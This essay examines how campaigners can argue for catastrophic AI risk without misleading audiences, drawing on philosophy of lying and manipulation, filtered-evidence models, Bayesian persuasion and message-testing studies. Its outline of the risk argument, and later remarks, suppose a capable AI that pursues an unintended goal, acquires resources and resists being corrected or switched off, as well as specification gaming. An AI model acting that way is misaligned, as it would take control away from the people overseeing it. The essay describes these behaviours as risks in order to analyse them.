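# Making a persuasive case for AI risk without misleading the audience

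## Why advocates reframe AI risk, and the two dangers in doing so

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or a disaster of similar scale. Many researchers and campaigners who take this possibility seriously want legislators, other scientists and the public to do the same, but they disagree about how to persuade them. Some state the conclusion outright, while others think a blunt statement quickly loses most listeners, so they begin with something gentler, such as a milder example or a picture. The gentler versions may well win more agreement, but they may also misdescribe the danger or leave people believing things for bad reasons.

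### The case in outline

The argument runs roughly as follows. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than by writing its rules themselves. What scores well can differ from what the developers wanted, so the system may end up with a goal nobody intended. ("Goal" here need only mean an outcome that the system's behaviour reliably steers towards.) In a weak system this is a nuisance that someone notices and fixes. It is more serious in a system that plans better than people do, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, acquires money and computing power, and prevents anyone from changing the goal. If such systems come to run enough of the economy, people may permanently lose the ability to correct them or switch them off, and with it control over their own future.

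Every step of this argument has critics. Some doubt that developers will build sufficiently capable systems any time soon. Some deny that training produces anything as coherent as a goal, and others expect developers to catch faults while they are small, through ordinary testing and out of commercial self-interest. Others think the whole argument is too speculative to support any estimate. Even those who accept it disagree about the chance of catastrophe, with estimates ranging from a few per cent to near certainty. An advocate is therefore arguing for a contested claim and could be wrong.

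### Why advocates expect the plain version to fail

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and many of them rank AI among the world's most serious problems. *EA can sound less weird, if we want it to*, posted on the movement's online forum on 25 May 2022, argues that sounding strange matters and that members can do something about it. Both claims went against attitudes common among members at the time. The post argues that the movement needs mainstream researchers and policymakers to listen, and that people discount ideas that sound absurd even when the evidence for them is overwhelming. It cites Peter Wildeford, who calls this the absurdity heuristic.

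A commenter on the post explained the problem somewhat differently. "An AI might kill us all" is the conclusion of a long argument, and a newcomer who hears only the conclusion fills in the rest with whatever comes to mind, usually walking robots from a film. The newcomer also judges the speaker for making an extraordinary claim without being able to support it in the time available. This explanation is kinder to the listener, because nobody can investigate every alarming claim, and it is reasonable to drop one whose premises look even less likely than its conclusion.

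Making AI risk sound ordinary can help if listeners reject it because it sounds strange, but if the argument is missing steps, advocates need to supply them, which takes longer but gives the listener something to check. Advocates often treat these two remedies as the same, though they can conflict. Another commenter pointed out that jargon frequently makes AI risk sound *less* strange, because listeners can take a phrase like "a goal-directed AI system" to be about something tame. When the same idea is worded as "an AI system may deliberately kill all the humans", they understand it perfectly well, but it sounds much odder.

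### What the post proposed

Writers on AI risk have long illustrated it with the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine is far cleverer than its makers, and it turns the whole planet, including the people, into paperclips and the means of producing them. The post recommends starting instead with a milder failure of the same form: someone asks an AI for X, and the AI achieves X by doing Y, which is bad and which nobody wanted. (Researchers call this specification gaming.) The extreme case is then a shorter step. The post also suggests that general audiences may never need to consider the extreme case, because the same mechanisms would prevent both. A commenter flatly disagreed, arguing that milder risks call for different remedies.

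The author recommended using pictures to show how large the future could be. People suffer from scope insensitivity, which means they react about equally to quantities that differ enormously, so a future containing trillions of people moves them little more than one containing billions. The number of future people matters to the case for AI risk because extinction would kill everyone now alive and also prevent every later generation from existing. A picture that shows the present beside the possible future makes the difference hard to miss, and the author kept one from Our World in Data on a phone to show people in conversation.

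The remaining proposal was to present a modest claim before a bolder one. This can resemble a "motte and bailey", the trick of defending a modest claim when challenged while relying on a bolder one the rest of the time. The trick is named after a castle with a strong tower (the motte) beside an exposed courtyard (the bailey). The author warned against it, but held that people will consider an idea more openly if they hear the modest claim first. That seems right, and teachers do it every day. However, it depends on the speaker eventually reaching the bold claim, and the suggestion that general audiences may never need to hear of paperclip maximizers means that some speakers may never do so.

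One commenter also doubted that many people could follow the advice, guessing that around 50 people in the world could make the case for AI risk sound less strange without changing its content. The commenter later lowered the guess to about 30, after asking some people to try and finding that they did worse than expected. Both the guess and the judgment of those attempts are one person's, but the lower figure is at least partly based on seeing people try.

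Another commenter objected on grounds of honesty that an advocate who talks mainly about the respectable worries is selecting evidence to suit a conclusion. The post's author conceded that trying to persuade risks "flatteringly mischaracterizing things or worsening epistemics", but replied that not every attempt must do so and that using visualisations seemed "pretty harmless".

The reply treats flattering mischaracterisation and harm to people's epistemics as one danger, but either can occur without the other. A flattering mischaracterisation makes a position, its holders or its evidence look better than an accurate description would. For example, saying that "people in AI safety mostly worry about social media dividing the country" makes them sound moderate, but it is false of many of them. Epistemics is the forum's word for how well a person or group forms beliefs, including how accurate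 those beliefs are and how readily they change with the evidence. Someone convinced by a frightening film clip may have an accurate view of the danger but may also have learned to judge other dangers by film clips.

### Explaining, persuading, framing

Suppose an advocate, Nora, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 per cent and is speaking to people new to the subject.

Explanation is meant to make people understand. Nora explains when she tells the room, "Developers can watch how a system behaves in their tests, but they cannot yet be sure how it will behave outside them." Persuasion is meant to change what people believe or do, as when she adds, "So write to your representative this week and ask for mandatory testing." The same facts can serve both purposes, but Nora would judge each by a different result. If a listener follows every step and goes home unconvinced, Nora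 has explained her point without persuading them.

Some specialists in communicating evidence think experts should stick to explanation. The first rule in *Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020), written with the COVID-19 pandemic in mind, is "Inform, not persuade", according to The Communication Initiative's summary. This means helping people understand what is known and letting them decide. Campaigners cannot follow this rule, because their job is to persuade, but they can follow the summary's other advice to be clear about their motives and share their sources.

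Framing means choosing which aspects of a matter to stress and in what words, without necessarily changing the facts. Robert Entman, in a passage reproduced in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, defines it as selecting parts of a perceived reality and making them more salient to promote a view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame or what to do. Nora is framing when she says "We have a nine in ten chance of getting through this century without an AI catastrophe" and doesn't mention the one in ten chance of a catastrophe. The odds are the same either way, but listeners may respond differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when told of a 90 per cent survival rate than when told of a 10 per cent death rate.

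Nora has to choose some frame, because she must mention one number first, but that does not excuse choosing one that will mislead. The encyclopedia uses an analogy to answer the common defence that nobody can avoid framing. A man on a packed underground train cannot avoid jostling people, but he can avoid using the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the closing doors.

### Lying and misleading

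Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by making a statement they believe is false to someone else, intending that the other person believe it. If Nora thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI will kill us all, she lies if she tells the room, "I think AI will probably kill us all." Her statement would still be a lie if the catastrophe then happened, because the definition depends on what the speaker believes. A person who keeps quiet about something, or who says something they believe is true in order to deceive, is not lying under this definition, though some philosophers would count both as lies.

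Most of the literature calls a true but deceptive statement "misleading". *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (Saul 2021) roughly defines a deliberately misleading statement as a truth that the speaker uses to lead the audience into a false belief. *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, repeats the stock political example from a book by Saul. President Clinton said "There is no improper relationship", which was true if his affair with Monica Lewinsky had ended by the time he spoke. Similarly, Nora misleads if someone asks whether she thinks AI could wipe out humanity and she answers, "Biased hiring software worries me a great deal." Her answer is true, but the questioner wrongly concludes that she has no larger fear.

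Saul also describes negligent misleading, which probably fits more advocates than deliberate deception does. A speaker misleads negligently by making a claim that is likely to mislead without taking enough care over whether it is. Her example is a health official who truthfully announces that confirmed COVID-19 cases are falling without considering the shortage of tests. How much care a person owes depends on their role. A bartender chatting with a friend can pass on an unchecked rumour about case rates without being negligent, but an official at a press conference cannot. Someone who speaks publicly for AI safety is closer to the official. Even a speaker who takes due care may end up misleading people if an editor cuts the caveat from an interview before the clip spreads. Saul treats this separately, as misuse by a third party.

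### Manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, but they usually distinguish it from both rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups most accounts of it under three ideas, which can be tested on one of Nora's sentences: "If you really loved your children, you would not need to see any more evidence."

On the first account, manipulation bypasses reason. Taken strictly, as in popular stories about subliminal advertising, this covers almost nothing that people do to one another. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a more usable version, defining manipulation as hidden influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Nora's sentence does not fit that definition, since everybody in the room can see what she is doing. A broader account that includes every non-rational influence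 would cover her sentence, but it would also cover graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

The second idea is that manipulation is trickery. A manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, misplaced attention, or an emotion that does not suit the situation. Nora's sentence is manipulative in this sense if the guilt it produces is unwarranted. This is hard to judge for AI risk, because how much guilt or fear is warranted depends on how large the danger is, which is disputed. Some philosophers therefore ask whether the *speaker* regards the induced state as faulty, and others ask whether it is faulty. An advocate who spreads terror they sincerely feel is not manipulative by the first test, but is by the second if the terror turns out to be excessive.

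The third account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug he isn't convinced he needs because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. Nora's sentence easily fits this account, because anyone who asks for more evidence looks like a bad parent. But the account doesn't explain misdirection or flattery. Many writers accept that manipulation takes more than one form, and some have given up on defining it.

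Michael Klenk's proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, comes closest to describing what campaigners are ordinarily tempted to do. On Klenk's view, a manipulator is careless about whether a method of influence shows people any reason to think or act as the manipulator wants. An organisation that tested twenty slogans about AI and kept whichever moved opinion most, without considering anything else about them, would therefore be manipulating people, even if all twenty were true.

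Nora's sentences are easy to judge because we know her beliefs and intentions. We seldom know these things about real advocates, and most of what they say is true, or at least sincerely meant. It is therefore still unclear what counts as a distortion when no single sentence is false, what makes an audience reason worse even when it ends up with the right belief, and which persuasive devices, if any, are as harmless as the post's author thought pictures were.

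## How true statements can mislead

The commenter who objected to the 2022 post on grounds of honesty had in mind an advocate who fears human extinction but spends a whole conversation on recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts and videos people see online. Many people worry that these systems are dividing the public, and the advocate could discuss them without saying anything false. The commenter thought the listener would still be worse off, because the advocate had filtered the evidence. The habit might harm advocates too, since people who repeat something for long enough tend to start believing it.

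As a safeguard, the commenter suggested "Bayesian honesty", the rule that speakers should not say things they expect to make their listeners' beliefs less accurate, even if each statement is true. (A Bayesian treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed formula as evidence comes in.) The commenter took the rule from the discussion of *Meta-Honesty*, a 2018 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk.

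Yudkowsky's own rule, which he first called the "Bayesian code of honesty", was different. He proposed that people be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and also be frank about when they would lie. Suppose a friend knows that Yudkowsky would lie to protect a fugitive but would never lie about a trip to the cinema. If he says he stayed at home last night, the friend can rule out the cinema but has learned nothing about whether he was helping a fugitive. Yudkowsky admits that a lie allowed by this rule is still deception, because real people do not keep every possibility in mind. Advocates mostly address strangers, who don't know when the speaker would lie, so advocates are better served by the commenter's version, which judges words by their effect on the people actually listening.

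### Evidence that somebody has picked

Yudkowsky described the underlying problem much earlier, in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). A salesman wants you to buy a box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids him to lie but does not make him tell you everything. He points to a blue stamp on the box, and boxes with diamonds carry blue stamps more often than empty ones. If you raise your estimate of the chance of a diamond for every such sign he shows you, he can make you believe whatever he likes, provided there are enough signs to choose from.

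You can avoid being misled by considering how you learned about the stamp. You have learned both that the box has a blue stamp and that a man who wants to sell you the box chose to mention it. Zack Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, shows how much this can matter with an example from Yudkowsky. A coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If she always reports those three flips, whatever they show, there is an 89 per cent chance that the coin favours heads. If she reports every head and no tails, the same report means that the other seven flips were tails, and the chance drops to 6 per cent.

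Economists and AI researchers both use versions of the idea that true statements can mislead. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on *filtered evidence*, the term means evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis, and such evidence can still be useful to a careful listener.

### Ten findings

Suppose researchers have published ten independent findings that bear on whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century. Five point towards a catastrophe, and each of these is twice as likely to turn up if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't (a likelihood ratio of 2). The other five point the other way just as strongly. Nora, the advocate, has read all ten and puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent. Her listener Priya has read none, but also starts at 10 per cent.

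Priya starts at 10 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each favourable finding doubles the odds and each unfavourable one halves them. If Nora presents only the five favourable findings and Priya takes them as a fair sample, the odds become 32 to 9, and 32 ÷ (32 + 9) is about 78 per cent. If Nora presents all ten, Priya ends up back at 10 per cent. Five true statements can therefore leave Priya with an estimate nearly eight times Nora's. Nora knows they move Priya in the wrong direction, so she breaks the rule of Bayesian honesty if she presents only those five.

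Suppose Priya knows that ten findings exist and that Nora presents every one that helps her case. The five that Nora left out must then be unfavourable, so Priya halves her odds five times and returns to 10 per cent without having seen them. To correct for the omissions in this way, Priya needs more than general suspicion. She has to know how many findings there are, that Nora knows them all and would have mentioned any favourable one, and roughly how strong the missing ones are. A newcomer to AI risk usually knows none of this.

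The table shows how much depends on them. Priya hears the same five findings in every row. (The figures treat each finding like a flip of Davis's coin.)

| What Priya believes about the five findings | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nora picked them at random from the ten | 78% |
| There is a 10% chance that Nora presented every favourable finding of the ten, and a 90% chance that she picked at random | 46% |
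| There is a 50% chance of each | 17% |
| Nora presented every favourable finding, and there are seven findings in all | 47% |
| Nora presented every favourable finding, and there are ten in all | 10% |
| Nora presented every favourable finding, and there are twenty in all | 0.01% |

A little doubt about Nora makes a large difference. If no catastrophe were coming, five findings picked at random would all be favourable only once in 243 tries, but a speaker who leaves out the unfavourable ones would present only favourable findings every time. Priya can also doubt Nora too much. In the last row, she wrongly believes there are twenty findings and concludes from Nora's evidence that there is almost nothing to worry about.

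Yudkowsky warned against dismissing any argument one dislikes on the grounds that someone must have filtered it. People usually know the best arguments for their own side already, so a new argument against it still counts. The blogger dkl9 adds in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (2023) that false claims are usually harder to argue for convincingly than true ones, so even a hired arguer's success is some evidence for the claim. That evidence is weaker when the listener is easy to convince, as people new to a technical subject often are.

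### When silence is informative

Priya works out what Nora left out by using an idea that economists call unraveling, which they trace to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Suppose five AI companies take a safety test and score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each can publish its score or stay silent, but it cannot fake one. Customers assume that a silent company has the average score of all the silent companies.

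If nobody publishes, customers assume that every company scored 3, the average. The companies with 4 and 5 look better if they publish, so they do. The average among the silent companies is now 2, so the company with 3 publishes as well. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the company with 2 publishes. Only the company that scored 1 stays silent, and customers can infer its score from its silence. Selective disclosure has hidden nothing, even though no law required the companies to publish.

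The result holds only under several conditions, though. Customers must know that every company has a score and that companies want to look safe. They must also notice when a company doesn't publish its score and think through what that implies. Publishing has to be cheap, and faking a score has to be impossible. If some companies never took the test, a company with a bad score can keep quiet and be mistaken for one of them. Nora's audience is in a similar position, because it cannot tell a finding she left out from one that doesn't exist.

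Silence also stops being informative when something other than a lack of arguments could explain it. In the comments on his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky explained that a listener's belief in the diamond should rise with each good point the salesman makes, then fall sharply when he says "Therefore", because the listener then learns that he has nothing more to offer. Another commenter imagined that lightning kills the salesman just after he announces his conclusion. The listener should then still think the chance of a diamond is about even, because the salesman never had the opportunity to run out of arguments. The same largely applies when a television producer cuts a speaker off to go to the weather.

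An opponent can sometimes supply facts that the audience cannot infer. If a critic of Nora's presents the other five findings, Priya gets back to 10 per cent without having to work out what Nora omitted. Courts rely on this, since one side or the other has a motive to bring up each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thought two clever arguers were almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has only two possible answers, but much less good when it has many sides. AI risk has many sides, because people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, when it might happen and what would prevent it. Two debaters who both expect powerful AI within ten years, for example, will leave out the evidence that it is much further off.

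### Choosing which test to run

In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, speakers already hold their evidence and decide what to reveal. Frechette (2017) classes both papers as cases where listeners can verify what they hear but the speaker makes no commitment in advance. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a speaker who chooses which investigation to carry out and commits in advance to reporting the full result, whatever it is. Lecture notes on *Bayesian persuasion models* (2025) suggest that this model suits the study of mandatory accounting rules, which require a manager to report bad figures as well as good ones.

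Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and both the prosecutor and the judge know this. The judge cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant has only a 30 per cent chance of being guilty. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions by designing an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are then guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. If the investigation incriminated one more innocent defendant, guilt would be slightly less likely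 than innocence in that group, and she would convict nobody.

The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, hears the whole result and reasons correctly, yet she convicts twice as many people as she would with perfect information. She also gains nothing from the investigation, because she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100 (the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence.

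The prosecutor has not broken the rule of Bayesian honesty. When the defendant is guilty, his investigation raises the judge's estimate of guilt from 30 per cent to 50. When the defendant is innocent, her estimate ends at either 50 per cent or zero, and averages about 21, which is below the original 30. So he can expect to move her towards the truth in both cases. The rule therefore misses something important, because he chose the investigation only to win convictions. A campaign group could commission a laboratory demonstration that was likely to look alarming whether or not the AI system was dangerous, and then report the result in full. Its audience would be worse off than the judge, because few people would know how the group had chosen the test. Kamenica (2019) limits the theory to people who understand how the information they receive came about.

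### How speakers and listeners judge it

Psychologists call it "paltering" when someone actively uses true statements to create a false impression. In experiments published in 2017, mostly about negotiation, Todd Rogers and colleagues found that people who palter tend to defend themselves by pointing out that they told the truth, while the people they mislead mind the false impression.

Yudkowsky quotes a similar result in *Meta-Honesty*, from *The surprising costs of silence*. *The surprising costs of silence* reports seven experiments, with 3,883 participants, that compared lies told for the listener's benefit with leaving information out for the same reason. Speakers often considered it more ethical to leave something out than to lie, while listeners often thought the opposite. The paper's explanation is that speakers think about the downsides of deception for themselves, such as guilt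 at breaking a rule, while listeners think about whether it helps or harms them.

These experiments studied well-meant deception, so they don't show how a legislator would feel if they discovered that a campaigner had left out half the evidence. But they do suggest that a campaigner's clear conscience is a poor guide to how the audience will react. Yudkowsky began to wonder whether his lifelong habit of avoiding literal falsehoods helped other people or only let him feel ethical.

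### What filtering does to speakers and movements

The 2022 commenter also worried about the advocates themselves. In *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (2019), Davis gives one reason for the worry. People who have a strong incentive to deceive, and who think honesty only means not lying, may become very good at misleading others without lying. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought that people who ask whether each sentence they say is literally true would learn to notice their own distortions.

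Both writers are guessing about psychology, and neither measured anything. They could both be right about different people. Someone who checks every sentence because they love accuracy probably does become more accurate, while a campaigner who needs a certain number of signatures by a deadline is closer to the person Davis describes.

When everyone in a movement leaves out the same kinds of facts, a listener who doubts one speaker learns little by asking another. Davis illustrates this with a town whose residents punish anyone who mentions too many facts that suit the rival party. Of the nine facts relevant to a decision, three suit the local party, three suit its rivals and three suit neither. Davis scores the town's discussion by how evenly it covers the nine facts, with a maximum of 3.17. If nobody mentions the three facts that suit the rivals, the score is 2.58. It rises to 3.03 if each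 resident mentions one of those facts and they don't all choose the same one.

Davis tells readers to be sceptical of these numbers because he made up the assumptions behind them. One reader also pointed out that the score gives six facts chosen to suit one side the same weight as six chosen fairly. This seems right, and it means the model understates the harm. The model still gives some reason to hope that advocates who each admit one inconvenient fact can together give a fairly complete picture, provided listeners hear from several of them.

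Davis also suggests that people who filter should say so and explain how, and concludes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". Nora could tell the room, "I'm going to describe the five findings that worry me most. There are five others, about as strong, that point the other way." That would be enough for Priya to get back to 10 per cent, although she would learn more if Nora described the other five too.

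### Hard cases for Bayesian honesty

The rule depends on what the speaker expects, so it works badly when the speaker is wrong. Victor has read the same ten findings as Nora but is convinced, for other reasons, that the chance of a catastrophe is 95 per cent. He presents only the five favourable findings, and Priya goes from 10 per cent to 78. Victor thinks she has moved in the right direction, so the rule lets him give the same speech it forbids Nora to give. If he is badly mistaken, he has misled Priya without breaking the rule. This gap is serious because the movement is full of confident people.

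Applying the rule to Priya's beliefs about the evidence as well can close most of the gap. Victor knows the findings are split five to five, but Priya now thinks they all point the same way. However sure he is about the catastrophe, he can't claim to have moved her belief about the findings in the right direction.

But the rule becomes easier to break once it covers more beliefs. Pruss (2021), in *A defense of probabilistic inconsistency*, observes that almost any evidence misleads people about some hypothesis. He thinks this matters only when the hypothesis is important and the evidence shifts belief in it a lot, as when a quack cancer cure beats the best medicine in a trial by chance. By that standard, Nora should worry about how people think the findings are split, because someone deciding how seriously to take AI risk will rely on it, but she need not worry that a remark about computer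 chips will give someone a slightly wrong idea of their price.

Mixed audiences cause a different difficulty, because the same finding can move some listeners closer to the speaker's own estimate and others further from it. Suppose Nora thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, while Ann thinks it is 2 and Ben thinks it is 60. If Nora tells them about one finding that supports the case for AI risk, Ann's estimate rises to about 4 per cent, but Ben's rises to 75. A finding against it would lower Ben's estimate to 43 per cent, but also Ann's to 1.

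The same finding can make one person more convinced and another less. In *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, the essayist Gwern describes listeners who assume that a speaker is giving them the best evidence available. If that evidence is weaker than they expected, they can reasonably become less convinced. So when Nora describes a single worrying experiment, someone who had never heard of any may become more worried, while someone who had expected dozens may become less worried.

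If the rule means that nobody's beliefs may move in the wrong direction, Nora can hardly say anything. If it means that the audience's beliefs must improve on average, she can speak, but she may make Ben's beliefs worse to improve Ann's. She would do better to state her own estimate of one in ten and describe findings on both sides. That gives Ann a reason to raise her estimate and Ben a reason to lower his, provided they trust Nora at least a little.

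Nora has to leave out nearly everything in a 30-second television slot. In a review of *Meta-Honesty*, Ben Pace (2019) admits that when he is mentally exhausted he may give people "a simple but slightly misleading answer that will lead to the right local action", though he would tell them so if they asked. That seems fair enough between friends, but television viewers can't ask, and people disagree about the right action on AI.

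A forum post on *the onion test for integrity* has a more useful standard for these occasions. It compares a person or institution to an onion, in which each layer may hide the one beneath but should not mislead people about it. Nora could pass this test in less than 15 seconds by saying, "I think there's about a one in ten chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century. Many researchers put it lower, and I can't do justice to either side in half a minute." A viewer who later looked up her longer work would find much more detail but no great surprise. If she spent the slot on recommender systems instead, the same viewer would be startled to learn that she had been worried about extinction all along.

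## Presenting a milder risk in place of the one feared

If Nora spent a television slot on recommender systems, she would seem like someone with an ordinary worry. That is a flattering mischaracterisation, because it gives the audience an inaccurate picture of her that it likes better than the accurate one. A speaker can do this without lying or even noticing the effect. Which picture is flattering depends on the audience. A parliamentary committee may think better of Nora if she sounds moderate, but among people who expect the worst, she would flatter herself by sounding more frightened than she is.

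### How it happens

An advocate can give a respectable reason in place of the real one. Someone asks Nora why she left her job to campaign about AI, and she says that chatbots give teenagers dangerous advice. She believes this, but she would not have left her job over it. If she would campaign just as hard after somebody fixed the chatbots, she has not given her real reason. She could honestly have said, "I'm here to talk about chatbots tonight, though they aren't what worries me most."

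An advocate can state their real concern so vaguely that the audience doesn't recognize it. A commenter on the 2022 post suggested telling newcomers that AI might be hard to control and that some experts therefore think it "could be really dangerous". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this could mean many things, including a chess-playing robot that mistakes a child's finger for a piece and breaks it. "It might kill everyone" is just as short, but it makes the scale of the feared harm clear.

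A motte and bailey requires switching between two claims. Suppose Nora collects 10,000 signatures for the statement "Companies should test AI systems before selling them", then tells a minister that 10,000 people share her fear of extinction. When a journalist objects, Nora points to the petition's mild wording. She could have started from the same modest claim honestly by telling people, before they signed, how she planned to use their signatures.

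One commenter defended putting the modest claim first by comparing it to a political party that, when recruiting members, talks about investing in public services before it mentions higher taxes. The cases differ because voters already know that taxes pay for public services, while people new to AI risk don't know that a talk about faulty software is leading up to a claim about human extinction.

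An advocate can also describe the argument accurately but misdescribe the people who make it. The commenter who objected to the post on grounds of honesty pointed out that large parts of the effective altruism movement were extremely frightened of AI, not just a bit worried. A legislator choosing an adviser from the movement would want to know that, whatever the merits of the argument. Nora could say it in one sentence: "We disagree about the odds, but many of us think extinction is a real possibility."

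Most omissions in a short description are harmless. When Nora says that developers adjust numbers until a system scores well, she leaves out the mathematics of training. A listener who learned the mathematics later would understand her claim better but would have no reason to feel tricked. But she would mischaracterise her view if she left out a part that would have changed what the listener thought of it.

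A speaker can honestly start with a milder risk if it is a step in the argument for the more serious one, and if the speaker makes clear that there are more steps. Specification gaming, in which an AI does what someone asked in a way nobody wanted, is part of the argument for extinction, so a listener who accepts it has accepted part of that argument. Job losses are a separate problem, because someone could be certain that AI will put millions out of work and be no closer to believing that it might resist being switched off.

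### Shah's objection

Shah's main complaint about milder risks was that they would not get people to do the right things. The post's claim that the same mechanisms would prevent both mild and extreme failures was, he wrote, "just not true". His argument runs as follows:

1. People who become convinced of a milder risk will support measures that reduce it.
2. Milder risks have plenty of remedies of their own.
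3. Most of those remedies do little to prevent extinction.
4. So convincing people of the milder risk does not lead them to support what would prevent extinction.

He gave three examples of such remedies. Companies could keep a less useful but safe version of a product, such as one that shows posts in date order, and switch to it when the AI misbehaves. Campaigners could press for a ban on some kinds of system, such as weapons that choose their own targets. Companies could also return to simple programs that follow rules people can read and check.

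Shah did not explain why each would fail to prevent extinction, but the reasons are fairly clear. A company can replace a recommender system because the system doesn't resist, whereas people fear an AI that would plan to avoid being switched off. A ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't cover a general-purpose system that writes software or runs a business. Rule-based programs cannot do most of what makes modern AI valuable, so some developer would keep building systems that aren't rule-based.

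Elsewhere in the thread, the post's author told another commenter that the claim was about milder examples of the same failure, not about problems such as bias. That only partly helps with the third premise, because a remedy can work on a weak system and fail on a strong one with the same fault.

Some advocates would reject the premise for a different reason. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI systems can worsen other existential risks, on top of the damage they do now. An advocate who believes this and campaigns on present harms isn't substituting a milder risk, because those harms are part of what they fear.

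One reply to Shah was that people who accept the milder case may be easier to convince of the rest, and that some of them would never have listened to the extreme version. Suppose a blunt talk persuades 5 people in 100 to take extinction seriously, and a gentler talk persuades 40 to take the milder risk seriously. The gentler talk does better only if more than 5 of those 40 later take extinction seriously too. Some people the blunt talk would have persuaded may also accept only the milder risk after the gentler one. Nobody in the thread had any real figures. Shah accepted the reply in the abstract, but said he would rather people discussed the milder argument with no particular connection to effective altruism or extinction.

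The commenter who suggested "really dangerous" argued that a blunt conclusion misleads people too. Someone at MIT might go to one event, never return, and years later help decide strategy at Google DeepMind. If all they remember is "an AI might kill us all", they will think of the group as people who were scared of film robots. If they remember that AI may be hard to control, a colleague can explain the rest. The vague statement at least leaves them unsure, instead of giving them a definite, memorable and false picture of a robot.

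This argument is right about film robots, but it supports giving reasons more than it supports withholding the conclusion. Shah said he would prefer no advice over the advice to "make EA ideas sound less weird without being misleading", because people following it would not notice when they were misleading others.

Shah and the commenter eventually agreed on different advice. The commenter conceded that a speaker can avoid sounding weird "by just not communicating any substance" and proposed "make EA more legible" instead. Legibility means laying out reasoning so that the listener can follow and check each step. On this view, sounding weird is a sign that the speaker has probably skipped some steps. Shah said he was generally happy with that.

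Merely calling AI "really dangerous" isn't legible, because nobody can check a claim that vague. But a legible claim can still misrepresent the speaker's reasons. Nora could spend an hour clearly explaining how chatbots harm teenagers, and her audience would still be mistaken about why she campaigns.

Shah also allowed an exception. When the commenter asked whether legibility would still matter if powerful AI were less than a decade away, he answered that it depended more on the speaker's aim. Researchers recruited with an illegible message would probably work on the wrong version of the problem. But someone seeking public support for a specific regulation should "by all means" use one, because the public doesn't listen long enough to take in anything else. His objection was about results, so it is weaker when the speaker wants public support rather than years of research.

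### A test of eighteen messages

Campaigners made almost the same case three years later. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public and that campaigns should begin with harms people already care about. Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which researches public attitudes to AI, and the others work at Blue State, an agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Their advice is about how to talk to people who don't share their own fear of the extreme outcome. They want regulation that would also reduce catastrophic risk, and in a footnote they tell readers in the AI safety community, "We were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger."

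Researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages picked at random, and the respondent chose the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), stops people from rating everything highly.

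Jobs scored best, followed by children, and existential risk scored worst. The paper's abstract overstates this by saying that existential risk came last in every demographic group. In the results section, it came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

A forced choice shows which message people prefer, but not how many people each one persuades, so the message that finishes last may still persuade many people and the winner hardly any. Nobody in the test had to sign or write anything. The researchers' focus groups also give some reason to doubt that the message about jobs would do best in practice. Participants cared deeply about their jobs, but they rarely connected them with politics and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

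Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme. A clumsy message about extinction could have pulled down that theme's average in the same way.

A British trial produced a similar result for extinction but not for jobs. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post by a technology founder, describes the trial. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition, so this trial came closer to measuring action.

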